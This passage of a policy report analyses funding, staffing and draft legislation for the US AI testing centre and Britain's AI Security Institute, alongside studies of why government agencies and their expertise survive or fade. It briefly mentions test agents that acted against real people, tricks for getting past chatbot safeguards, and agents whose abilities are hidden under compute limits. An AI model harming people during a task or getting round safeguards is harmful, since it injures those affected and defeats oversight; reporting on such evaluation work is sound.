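The statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations law set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Because the statement set no minimum for the centre, NIST could have spent less on it and more on other AI projects without going against the statement.

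Even the full $10 million is only about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST's budget and policy directors presented a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House committee's briefing gives $27 million for the same plan. The figures appear to differ because NIST counted the whole $17 million increase in its AI budget as the centre's, while the committee left out about $0.9 million of routine adjustments.

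The increase would support 34 new posts for AI work. If the centre has 20 to 25 people and most of the new posts are there, its staff would more than double. The increase comes to about $470,000 per post, well above a government salary, leaving some money for computing and equipment. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, weaknesses and national security threats.

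The rest of NIST would shrink under the administration's request, which would cut funding for the agency's laboratory programmes from $844 million in 2026 to $729 million. Funding for biotechnology and biomanufacturing would fall by a third, from $57 million to $38 million. This could affect the centre too, because NIST wants it to test for chemical and biological threats, and a small testing team would benefit from experienced biologists elsewhere in the agency.

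Congress had not settled any of this by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill on 13 May on a party-line vote (Bloomberg Government, *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod*, 2026). Its laboratory total, $725 million, is slightly below the administration's. The Senate's version came out only on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun, and was still a draft for committee discussion (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). It is more generous to science overall, with modest increases for NASA's science programmes and the National Science Foundation, where the House wanted deep cuts (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026).

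A temporary law keeps agencies running until 11 December. Such laws generally continue the previous year's funding and don't allow agencies to start new activities. The centre has therefore spent the first two months of the budget year on roughly its old funding, although it was supposed to more than double in size that year. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the 2027 funding levels as still unsettled. If Congress passes another temporary law, the 34 posts will probably be delayed again, and applicants with offers from AI companies may accept those instead.

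### The bill to put the centre into law

The centre has no statute of its own, so the Commerce Department can rename, reorganise or close it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to give it one. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which would combine a statute for the centre with wider AI rules, including one that would override many state AI laws. Obernolte also has a separate bill for the centre alone, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which has the advantage that its supporters don't need to win the argument over state laws first.

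On 25 June the House Science Committee approved the separate bill by 29 votes to 0. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text it worked from, would require the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The centre would evaluate AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers, study foreign models, and help NIST's laboratories with standards. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Congress could track this formal route to the president's advisers more easily than the informal one reported in November.

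The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The centre could spend only what Congress then appropriated, which could be half that amount or nothing. Congress has already funded the centre without an authorising statute, providing up to $10 million for 2026.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and proposed $100 million, but he then withdrew the amendment, apparently to keep the bill moving. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he conceded that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed and expected a better estimate by the time the full House took up the bill. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million, but he warned against authorising the centre in a way that could "undermine future progress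 on the bill".

Obernolte also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the limit on technical experts. The bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff. Obernolte acknowledged that the right number was unclear. The limit applies to appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the general power to appoint the centre's employees, so a strict reader could apply it to everyone. Obernolte and the committee treated it as a limit on technical experts only.

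According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and tracking AI systems that do AI research by themselves. These amendments would add to the centre's duties, but its proposed budget stayed the same.

Under the committee's text, the whole section would expire five years after it became law, although MeriTalk had reported in January that Obernolte's legislation would make the centre's work permanent. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the centre's legal basis would end in January 2032, about eight months before the end of the last year for which the bill authorises money. Engineers hired in the centre's third year would know the expiry date when they joined. Congress could renew the law, as it often does with such laws, but the bill would replace an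 office that the administration can close at any time with one that closes automatically unless Congress renews it.

The bill would also leave several of the problems of 2026 in place. The director "may" publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, so the halt in publication could continue. A president could still have a director fired within days, because the bill includes no protection against dismissal. Companies could still refuse to share their models. Although everyone involved describes the bill as a way to preserve the existing centre and its staff, the text mentions neither.

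Committee approval sent the bill to the full House. To become law, it must pass the House and Senate and be signed by the president. In July, Obernolte still said the centre probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios agreed that it would benefit from more resources. The executive branch gave the centre its new name in autumn, and the bill uses a different one.

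### How much of the centre's expertise has survived

The table scores the centre in November 2026 on the five things that people may mean by survival.

| Layer | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Still part of NIST, under its third name | Survived |
| Its people | Two directors gone in 2026; an unknown number of other departures since 2025 | Damaged |
| Their working knowledge | Published a full evaluation in May 2026; has since stopped publishing | Unknown |
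| Its function | Testing has a place in the 2027 plans, but public reporting has stopped and other agencies lead on classified hacking tests | Partly moved |
| Its access and authority | Voluntary agreements, no enforcement powers, informal reporting to the White House | Weak from the start, now less independent |

The score for working knowledge is the most important and the least certain. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that in spring 2026 the centre had people who could test an advanced model and write up the results. If those people are still there, the centre could do the same work now, and its lack of publications would be weak evidence about its ability. If they left over the summer, it might have to relearn the work.

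The government may also have lost less than the centre's decline suggests. The NSA has far more money and many more security specialists than the centre, so the government as a whole may now be better at testing models for hacking ability than it was in 2025. But the June order covers hacking and doesn't replace the centre's work on standards or its public comparisons of American and Chinese models. Results that stay classified are also of little use to a hospital choosing an AI system or a university team trying to improve a test.

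### What a single case can establish

The American case shows that a government can damage its AI testing capacity without cutting the money for it, so tracking the budget alone can miss the damage. The centre's budget stayed at around $10 million while its parent agency dismissed staff and the centre was renamed twice, had three heads in four months and was ordered to stop publishing.

This case can't show how much each of these events mattered, because they happened so close together. The dismissals, the change of president and the first director's departure happened within a few weeks of each other in early 2025. The publication stop, the NSA's new role and the second resignation came within two months in mid-2026. Throughout, AI companies were offering the same specialists several times a government salary. An engineer who left in July might have had four reasons for leaving and might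 not have known which was decisive.

Money may still have mattered, even though the budget was flat. Ten million dollars pays for only a very small team, which is easier to disrupt. An office with 200 people and several deputy directors might have got through the same year with much less trouble. Britain's institute had such a team and did better, but it also had more political support, a longer spending plan and a prime minister who quoted its advice in public. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of money from the effect of political support.

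The 2027 appropriation will help a little to show whether the centre's problems are financial or political. If Congress grants close to $28 million and the centre quickly hires good people and keeps them, the small budget was part of the problem. If the money arrives and the posts stay empty because the centre has no permanent director and cannot publish, the main obstacle is political. The two causes may still be hard to separate, because a White House that wants the centre to grow might appoint a director and lift the publication ban in the same month that the money arrives.

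## Theories of why expertise should fade or last when money ends

Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the American testing centre has yet faced a sudden end to its funding, so forecasts for them have to rely on research on other organisations. That research supports three rival accounts. In the early-exit account, staff see the end date coming and leave before it, taking unwritten knowledge with them. In the lasting-posts account, temporary money creates jobs and services that governments then find hard to give up. In the political account, what happens to an agency depends mostly on who holds power and how well its founders protected it.

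### Early exit

An end date makes a job less valuable to the person who holds it, because unemployment becomes more likely. Schwerdt (2008), in *Labor Turnover before Plant Closure*, explains why workers would then search harder for other jobs and be willing to accept lower pay. Those with the best prospects get more offers and quit sooner, so an employer can lose its most employable people before it cuts any posts. Managers may have the opposite effect if they dismiss the least productive workers first and keep the best until the end.

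To find out which effect was stronger, Schwerdt used social security records of private-sector workers in Austria whose workplaces closed in the 1980s. People who left in the last six months before the closure had earned more than those who stayed to the end, and they did better afterwards in pay and employment. Those who left earlier looked much like people leaving workplaces that stayed open.

Specialists on a fixed-term grant might leave earlier than these Austrian workers, because they know the end date from their first day. Or they might wait longer, because a grant can be renewed, while a closed factory usually stays closed.

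Employees are more likely to leave early when other employers pay well. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, Bertelli and Lewis (2012) borrow a model in which an employee is worth M to other employers and M + S to the current one, where S is the value of skills useful only in the current job, such as knowing an agency's internal accounting system. If S is positive, the current employer can outbid the others and the employee stays.

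A government often can't bid as much as an expert is worth to it. Suppose an engineer is worth £1 million a year to an AI company and £1.2 million to a government AI institute, because the engineer knows how the institute's secret tests work. The institute should outbid the company, but the British institute pays staff below its senior leadership no more than £145,000, so it would lose the engineer despite valuing them more.

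Bertelli and Lewis tested the model with a survey of US federal executives in 2007 and 2008. About a third of those invited responded. Executives whose jobs required agency-specific expertise were generally less likely to plan to leave. But where senior colleagues often moved to firms that did business with the agency, the executives with the most agency-specific expertise were slightly more likely to plan to leave. Bertelli and Lewis conclude that the people who leave are capable, not just those the agency was happy to lose. The survey measured intentions, though, and some executives who planned to leave will have stayed.

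How much an institute loses when someone leaves depends on how much of their knowledge is written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, an article on where countries find nuclear weapons experts, uses Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so it can be stored in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so people mostly have to learn it from other people. An institute's test code is explicit knowledge, but its engineers rely largely on tacit knowledge to tell when a surprising result means the test is broken.

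David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, measured losses of this kind among ambulance companies in Mississippi. They followed individual paramedics between 1991 and 2005, which let them separate the experience companies lost because paramedics got out of practice from what they lost because paramedics left. Staff turnover caused twice as much loss as lack of practice.

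Other economists think such losses have been exaggerated. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem?*, Morris Kleiner and colleagues studied aircraft manufacturing and argue that simpler causes can explain the drops in productivity that earlier researchers attributed to forgetting. Even if many experts leave early, the harm could therefore be smaller than the number of departures suggests.

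### Lasting posts

The economist Milton Friedman joked that nothing is as permanent as a temporary government programme. *Do Intergovernmental Grants Create Ratchets in State and Local Taxes?* (Sobel and Crowley, 2010) gives several reasons why he might be right. The employees and recipients who depend on a programme fight to keep it, and officials and politicians connected with it argue for it too. Lobbyists who learned their trade while grant money was plentiful turn to other parts of the budget when it stops.

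Some grants are meant to have this effect. In 2010 Morgantown, West Virginia, began receiving federal money to hire two police officers for three years, after which the city had to pay them itself.

Routines and past investment can also make a programme harder to stop. A ministry that gets a briefing on every new AI model will notice when the briefings end. Keeping a secure testing laboratory is cheaper than building another one later, so the existing equipment may be a reason to continue, even though the money already spent on it is not.

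Sobel and Crowley examined whether federal grants had a lasting effect on the finances of the 50 US states, using data from 1995 to 2008. A dollar of grants raised state spending by only about 27 to 36 cents in the same year, because states used the rest to hold down their own taxes. In later years, states raised about 33 to 42 cents more of their own revenue for each grant dollar they had received, which is roughly what they would need to sustain all the extra spending.

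This is weaker evidence about temporary grants than it first appears, because the data mix temporary and permanent grants. A state's grants in one year also closely track its grants in the next, so it is hard to separate what happens after a grant ends from what happens while similar grants continue. In a smaller study of Pennsylvania counties, Sobel and Crowley found a lasting effect for state grants but no clear one for federal grants. *Asymmetries in the Response to Increases and Decreases in Intergovernmental Grants*, which uses national totals, found that state and local spending falls after a grant cut by about as much as it rises after an increase. If that is the usual pattern, most programmes shrink when their funding ends. Follow-up studies of individual posts are a more direct test than either set of totals.

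AI institutes have unusual supporters. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the American centre, and institutes in several countries rely on Britain's free testing software. But very few voters would notice if an institute closed, whereas a town would soon notice having fewer police officers.

A government can also keep a post but lose the person in it, as in the hypothetical small country that made its testing office permanent after most of the engineers had left. The lasting-posts account could therefore be right about money even if expertise is lost in the way the early-exit account describes.

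### Political design

The political scientist Terry Moe reasoned that a group that wins an election can design an agency as it likes, but will eventually lose power, and the next winners may take over the agency and undermine it. He expected founders to protect the agency by writing detailed duties into law, hiring professionals who will defend their own independence, limiting political oversight, and placing the agency in a friendly part of government (summarised in De Figueiredo 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*).

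In the United States these protections last because laws are hard to pass. Either chamber can reject a bill and the president can veto it, so opponents of an agency need broad support to repeal its statute. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that statutes don't give this protection in a parliamentary system, where a single majority can undo what the last one did. If they are right, a statute would protect Britain's institute less than a similar one would protect the American centre, although it could still give the institute powers over companies.

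The five-year expiry in the House committee's bill for the American centre would reverse this advantage. The centre's opponents would only have to block a renewal, and the obstacles that normally protect an agency would help them do it.

Legal protection also has a drawback. Moe thought that founders who fear their successors choose rigid procedures they would never choose on technical grounds. For an AI institute, the worst case would be a law that lists the tests it must run, because many would be out of date before the next election.

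De Figueiredo accepts much of this but argues that Moe treated political uncertainty as the same everywhere. In de Figueiredo's model, two groups compete for power repeatedly, and each can dismantle the other's programmes when it wins. If both gain enough from stability, they can do better by leaving each other's programmes alone. Greater uncertainty about who will win makes this restraint easier to sustain, because each side expects to need it from the other. When one side is fairly sure of winning, only the weaker side protects its programmes from interference.

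The British institute has survived under both main parties, which would fit de Figueiredo's model but may only mean that every prime minister so far has wanted its work. Moe warns in *Power and Political Institutions* against assuming that institutions benefit everyone involved, since they may also let the powerful impose their will on others.

A statute can't guarantee that an agency survives. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency stopped being a separate agency in 1999, when the State Department took over its functions, as *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* notes. Political scientists have tested Moe's argument more broadly by studying how long US agencies last.

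Politics can also drive out experts while their agency survives. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* examined federal career records from 1988 to 2011. Most of the civil service was stable, but changes of president appeared to affect senior career staff most in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. In Bertelli and Lewis's survey, executives were more likely to plan to leave if senior civil servants had little influence over policy.

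Influence over policy matters partly because it makes up for lower pay. Bertelli and Lewis describe an argument by Sean Gailmard and John Patty that if political superiors can overrule officials, those officials won't spend years acquiring expertise that only their agency values. An engineer who turned down an AI company to shape government policy has less reason to stay once ministers stop reading the test results.

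Political and market pressures can be hard to separate. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, had 15 to 20 percent of its jobs vacant when Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005. Bertelli and Lewis write that many of its managers had left because they were unhappy with political intervention or with the agency's merger into a larger department. Good jobs elsewhere made it easy for them to leave.

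### An illustrative team of 100

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much damage early exit could do. An AI institute has 100 specialists, and in a normal year it loses 15 and hires 15. In the last year of its grant, 35 leave and it can't hire anyone, because it has no money to pay them beyond the end date. The new grant arrives six months late, and half of the remaining 65 leave during the gap. After that, the institute hires 30 people and loses 15% of its existing staff each year.

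The table compares this institute with one whose government agrees to the renewal two years ahead, and with one that, after the gap, can hire only 15 people a year.

| Point in time | Late renewal, 30 hires a year | Late renewal, 15 hires a year | Renewal agreed two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the last grant year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End of the grant | 65 | 65 | 100 |
| End of the six-month gap | 32 | 32 | 100 |
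| One year later | 57 | 42 | 100 |
| Two years later | 79 | 51 | 100 |
| Three years later | 97 | 58 | 100 |
| Original staff still there at that point | 20 | 20 | 48 |

The institute with the late renewal loses slightly more people before the money stops than during the gap. Its budget recovers fully after a six-month interruption, and its headcount almost recovers after three years. But only about 20 of the original specialists are left by then, compared with 48 at the institute that knew early what would happen to its funding. It also has to hire 90 people to reach that headcount, while the other institute needs to hire about 68 over the whole four and a half years.

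Slower hiring does much more harm than the table's first column shows. At 15 hires a year, the institute would still have only about 74 specialists six years after the gap. The EU's AI Office recruits slowly, so this is a real risk there.

The example optimistically assumes that an early renewal prevents all of the extra departures. Some people would leave anyway if their own contracts were about to expire. But if the lasting-posts account is right, the figure of 35 departures is too high, because staff would expect the government to find the money and would have less reason to look for other jobs.

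### Whether fast-ageing skills are worth keeping

AI evaluation changes much faster than ambulance work, and a difficult test may become useless within months. One could argue that a government loses little when an evaluator leaves, because much of what that person knows will soon be obsolete.

David and Brachet make a general version of this argument, and their model shows how far it goes. A worker starts a period with a stock of experience, *e*, and gains new experience, *φ*, during it. A share *λ* of the old experience stays useful if the worker remains. If the worker leaves, the employer keeps only a share *γ*, and a recruit's new experience is worth a fraction *μ* of an established worker's. Replacing an average worker then costs the employer:

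*e*(*λ* − *γ*) + *φ*(1 − *μ*)

The first part is the old experience that leaves with the worker, and the second is the loss from having a newcomer in the job. Technological change lowers *λ*, which shrinks the first part but not the second.

Suppose that *e* is 10, *φ* is 4 and *μ* is 0.5. In a slow-moving field, *λ* might be 0.9 and *γ* 0.3, so replacing someone would mean losing 6 + 2 = 8 units of experience. In a fast-moving field, *λ* might be 0.4 and *γ* 0.1, because old records lose value too. The loss would then be 3 + 2 = 5 units, which is smaller but still more than a year of new experience if each period is a year.

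A pause in the work is also more harmful when old experience quickly loses its value. The team then depends mainly on what it has learned recently, and if it stops testing for six months, it learns nothing new. An institute might therefore cope fairly well with losing a few veterans while testing continues, but badly if everyone stops testing.

Some knowledge lasts. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that some, but not all, of an aircraft maker's production experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. In AI evaluation, a trick for getting past one chatbot's safeguards will probably become outdated quickly. The British institute's finding that limits on computing power can hide an agent's abilities will probably stay useful longer.

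Companies' trust in testers may last longer still. Developers that voluntarily share unreleased models need confidence that testers will keep secrets and report results fairly, and they probably place some of that confidence in particular people. A new team could therefore inherit the written agreement but still have to earn the developers' trust. This matters less in the EU, where the AI Office can demand information.

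AI tools may also reduce the damage from departures by letting a smaller team do the same work. If agents can write tests, run them and draft the reports, the 32 specialists left after the gap in the example might handle what once took 100. The agents' logs would preserve some knowledge that used to be in people's heads.

This is a good reason not to treat headcount as a measure of capacity, but a weaker reason to accept losing experienced staff. Somebody still has to decide whether an automated test measures the right thing, and one resignation from a team of ten removes a tenth of the people who can. An institute may also have to rely on tools made by the companies whose models it tests, which would make independent human judgement more important.

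### How to tell the accounts apart

The most useful evidence would be records of when experienced specialists left teams whose grants ended long before or after a change of government. If early exit is the main danger, departures should rise in the months before the grant ends, even where ministers support the work and eventually renew the money. If temporary money creates lasting posts, the government should take over the salaries, and departures should stay close to their normal rate when the grant ends and after the next change of government. If politics matters most, departures should change little when the grant ends but rise when people who don't want the work take power, even if the team still has years of funding left.

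## Statistical studies of how long government agencies survive

Political scientists have tracked more than a thousand American and British public bodies to learn when and why governments close them. More than half of the US agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997. An agency's risk of ending was higher a few years after its founding than in its first year, and it rose by about two-thirds under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. These studies mostly test the political account of how capacity is lost, and they record when an organisation ended but not when its specialists left.

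### The termination hazard

The termination hazard is the chance that a government will abolish an agency in a given year if the agency still exists when the year begins. If a government founds 100 agencies at once and closes 21 of them over the next four years, the hazard in the fifth year is calculated from the 79 that remain.

| Year of life | Agencies at the start | Closed that year | Termination hazard | Left at the end |
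|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 98 |
| 2 | 98 | 5 | 5.1% | 93 |
| 3 | 93 | 9 | 9.7% | 84 |
| 4 | 84 | 5 | 6.0% | 79 |

The government closes five agencies in year two and another five in year four, but the hazard is higher in year four because fewer agencies are left.

Nobody knows how long the last 79 will survive, so survival analysis, the statistical method behind these studies, counts them as having lasted at least four years. Leaving them out would make agencies seem shorter-lived than they are. Studying mainly agencies that have already lasted a long time has the opposite effect. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 US agencies had ended, which suggested that agencies hardly ever end. But Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's sample missed every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973.

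### US agencies founded from 1946 to 1997

Lewis compiled a new list of federal agencies from their official directory, the *United States Government Manual*. The list leaves out advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small for the directory. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Only renaming an agency or moving it whole into a larger one did not count.

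Lewis reports that 62% of these agencies had ended by the end of 1997. But the article counts 251 terminations among 426 agencies, which is 59%, so the 62% looks like an arithmetic error. A later version of the data has 250 terminations among 423 agencies, also 59%. The main statistical model covers 6,477 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), so an agency's average chance of ending in a given year was about 3.9%.

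The table shows how much the hazard changed under different conditions, calculated from Lewis's estimates with other factors held constant.

| Condition | Hazard compared with other agencies or years |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the founding | 1.7 times |
| President and Congress from the same party | 2.0 times |
| Wartime | 2.6 times |
| Founded by statute, not executive action | 0.5 times |
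| Designed to be temporary | 3.7 times |
| Has its own line in the budget | 0.9 times (no clear effect) |

If an agency has a 4% chance of closing each year, it has about a 15% chance of closing during a four-year presidential term. Under a president from the other party, that chance rises to about 24%, which is a serious risk, though most agencies still survive the term.

An agency's risk of termination is greatest when one party founded it while controlling both Congress and the presidency, and the other party then wins both. Lewis gives the increase as 236%, apparently by adding the separate percentages. But the effects in the model multiply, so the hazard is nearly five times that of an agency whose founding parties still share power.

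The American AI testing centre began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. In January 2025 a Republican president took office with a Republican Congress. By Lewis's estimates, that change would roughly triple an agency's risk of being terminated at any given time. The centre is also not protected by a statute.

Some temporary agencies closed because they had finished a job, so the group's high hazard partly reflects success. This makes the figure weaker evidence about time-limited funding than it seems.

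### Why the hazard rises and then falls

Political scientists used to disagree about which agencies were most at risk. Anthony Downs thought new agencies were, because they had not yet built outside support. Theories of political design, such as Terry Moe's, suggest that new agencies are the safest, because the politicians who founded them are still in power.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is any good. They rarely see its everyday work. They learn mainly from occasional scandals and failures, or from cases where it acts against their wishes. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait until the evidence against it is strong. In simplified form, they close it the first time that:

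*Z* − *λt* > *C* + *W*

Here *Z* is the total harm the agency has caused politicians by age *t*, and *λ* is the harm an average agency causes per year. *C* is the cost of closing the agency, and *W* is an extra margin that reflects the value of waiting to learn more.

Suppose *λ* is 1, *C* is 4 and *W* is 1, and each failure does politicians 3 units of damage. An agency with one failure in its first year has a score of 3 − 1 = 2, which is below the threshold of 5, so it survives. With three failures by the end of year three, its score is 9 − 3 = 6 and the politicians close it. Few agencies can do that much damage in their first year, so the hazard of closure starts low. It falls later because most of the worst agencies have already been closed.

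Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a cleaned-up version of Lewis's data that excluded temporary agencies. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 (57%) had ended. The table shows the odds of termination relative to an agency's first year, calculated from their year-by-year estimates.

| Year of life | Odds relative to the first year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.6 |
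| 8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 |

The age at which an agency's risk of termination peaks is uncertain. Carpenter and Lewis put it at five years in their summary and twelve in their conclusion, and the difference in risk between the first and fifth years only just passes a lenient statistical test. A safer conclusion is that the risk rises after the first year and stays high for several years. Changes in party control do not seem to explain this pattern, because the estimates already account for them. Carpenter and Lewis could not rule out that the risk rises because agencies become more expensive to run during their early years.

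The British and American AI institutes both turned three in November 2026, so they are in this riskier period. Their survival so far is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. But an agency can last a long time even with a doubled hazard. An agency with a 6% hazard in each of years two to five has a 78% chance of surviving all four.

If the model is right, a visible failure would also endanger an institute more than mediocre work that nobody notices. But Britain's institute got more money in the year its test agents acted against real people, so one failure was evidently not enough to turn ministers against it.

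In the model, an agency continues until politicians decide to close it, so their hesitation protects it. Time-limited funding reverses this effect, because a minister who waits another year for evidence before renewing a grant could end the programme.

### Closures when money is short

Carpenter and Lewis found fewer agency closures when deficits were high, even though politicians often present closures as a way to save money. When the federal budget balance improved by $102 billion in 1995 dollars, a typical variation over the period, the hazard of closure rose by about half.

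Their explanation is that closing an agency costs money at first. The government may owe severance pay, and it still has to pay another agency to do the work. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that most of her department's programmes would continue even if Congress abolished the department. She cited an official study that found an earlier abolition plan would save only $3.5 million, by cutting the secretary's own office and staff.

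The deficit result is fragile. Governments may create large new agencies in good years and merge old ones into them. When Carpenter and Lewis accounted for the number of agencies created each year, the effect in the same model shrank from about 50% to about 10% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. It held up somewhat better in two other models.

Even if the effect is real, it probably protects AI institutes less than other agencies, because a government can easily let a group of 24-month contracts expire.

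### Agencies that presidents cannot easily control

Congress can limit a president's influence over an agency, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) estimates how such limits affect an agency's chance of lasting 50 years.

| Feature | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
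| Exempt from normal White House budget review | Nearly 60% | 20% |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 35% | 25% |
| Regulatory duties | 48% | 25% |

Agencies established by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50. Requiring an agency's leaders to include members of both parties more than doubled its chance of lasting 50 years. But commissions without such protections did worse than ordinary agencies with a single head, so putting a board in charge does not by itself help an agency last.

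Lewis argues that protected agencies change less with each new president and so stay closer to what Congress wants. Fixed terms don't make an agency any harder to abolish, so the result for them supports this argument. But Congress may give the most protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters. Lewis accounted for what each agency did and for the political situation at its founding, but had no direct measure of its outside support. The 50-year figures are less certain than the 15-year ones because only agencies founded in the late 1940s could have reached that age.

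The House committee's bill would give the American testing centre only one of these protections, a statute, and its five-year expiry would partly cancel the benefit.

### British public bodies

British governments seem to close bodies more often than American ones. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) followed 723 bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, such as regulators and expert committees, from 1985 to 2008. It counted 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years, a hazard of 7.4% a year, which is nearly twice the American figure. Part of the gap arises because the British data include advisory committees, which Lewis's American data exclude.

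Greasley and Hanretty expected bodies to be at greater risk when a government took office whose views differed sharply from those of the government that founded them. They found no such effect. The hazard ratio for this difference in views was 1.00 (uncertainty range 0.89 to 1.12). British parties may be exercising the mutual restraint that de Figueiredo described, or the bodies may adapt enough to satisfy each new government.

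A body's type and purpose mattered more. Regulators had half the hazard of bodies that represented groups such as consumers. Bodies that provided expertise had about three-quarters the hazard of those representative bodies, although this result was less certain. Non-ministerial departments and executive bodies had about half the hazard of advisory committees. Together, these estimates imply that an expert advisory committee had nearly three times the hazard of a regulator with executive powers.

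Public debt had little effect on whether young government bodies were closed. Under an average government, an extra five percentage points of debt relative to national income raised a five-year-old body's hazard of closure by only about 6%. Right-wing governments closed more bodies at normal levels of debt, while left-wing governments reacted more strongly when debt was high.

These factors are a poor basis for predicting how long any one body will last. Given two random bodies, the model correctly predicts which will end first about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The data also stop before October 2010, when a coalition government announced a large reduction in the number of public bodies. *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015) analyses that episode separately.

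*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) examines executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies carry out government work under a department. The study found that ministers tend to close agencies that previous ministers created, especially agencies that get a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to be closed.

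The result is a reason not to assume that good work will protect an AI institute. But official targets may be a poor measure of how useful an agency is, so ministers could have been responding to real weaknesses that the targets missed.

The two British studies seem to disagree about how politics affects survival, but they looked at different bodies and different kinds of political change. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies and measured how far a government's views were from those of the government that created the body. James and colleagues found that agencies are at risk from new ministers who want to make their mark, which can happen even when the same party stays in power.

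Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't closely match the bodies in either study. It is probably closer to the executive agencies, because it is part of a department and ministers control it directly. AI also gets a lot of media attention. The institute has outlasted a change of governing party, but it could still be at risk from a minister who wants to replace it with a body of their own.

### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

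The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until 1995. Like an AI institute, it employed specialists to turn technical evidence into advice for politicians.

By the averages in these studies, the Office of Technology Assessment should have been fairly safe. It was established by statute, exempt from White House budget review, and more than 20 years old. The government was also running a deficit. But after Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they closed the office within a year.

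Republican leaders said they wanted to cut Congress's own spending. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented that the office had expanded into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care. The office's budget was only about $22 million a year. Its protections limited the president's influence, but its opponents were in Congress, which funded it and was its main client.

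Congress stopped appropriating money for the office but never repealed the statute that authorised it. The office lost its staff of about 140 people. Its reports survived in archives, so a congressional aide could still read a study from 1994 but could no longer ask the team to update it.

No other body immediately took over the whole job. The Congressional Research Service and GAO, Congress's audit office, continued to answer technical questions. GAO tried out technology assessments in 2002, seven years after the closure, and set up a science and technology team in 2019. By then the old office had been gone for about as long as it had existed, and an analyst who was 40 at the closure would have been in their sixties. Congress had regained much of the function, but largely without the original staff.

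Herbert Simon and his colleagues argued in 1950 that agencies survive by finding legislators, clients and other groups who will lend them political power, and the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment fits that argument. The office worked mainly for congressional committees, whose Democratic chairs lost their posts in the same election that brought its opponents to power. Scientists who valued its reports had much less influence over the budget.

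Nobody has properly tested the network argument on a large scale. Carpenter and Lewis thought a test could require measuring outside support separately for every agency in every year, more than 6,500 measurements in all. In *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, Dommett and Skelcher (2014) write that researchers usually explain survival by an agency's structure, but they themselves examine how agencies respond to threats. The better survival of regulators is consistent with the network argument, because regulated companies and the people they serve often care what happens to the regulator, but it could also be due to the regulators' legal powers.

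If the argument is right, Britain's institute has a better chance of surviving than the Office of Technology Assessment had. Its supporters include foreign institutes, AI companies and politicians from both main parties, and these groups are less likely to all lose their influence at once.

### What counts as the death of an agency

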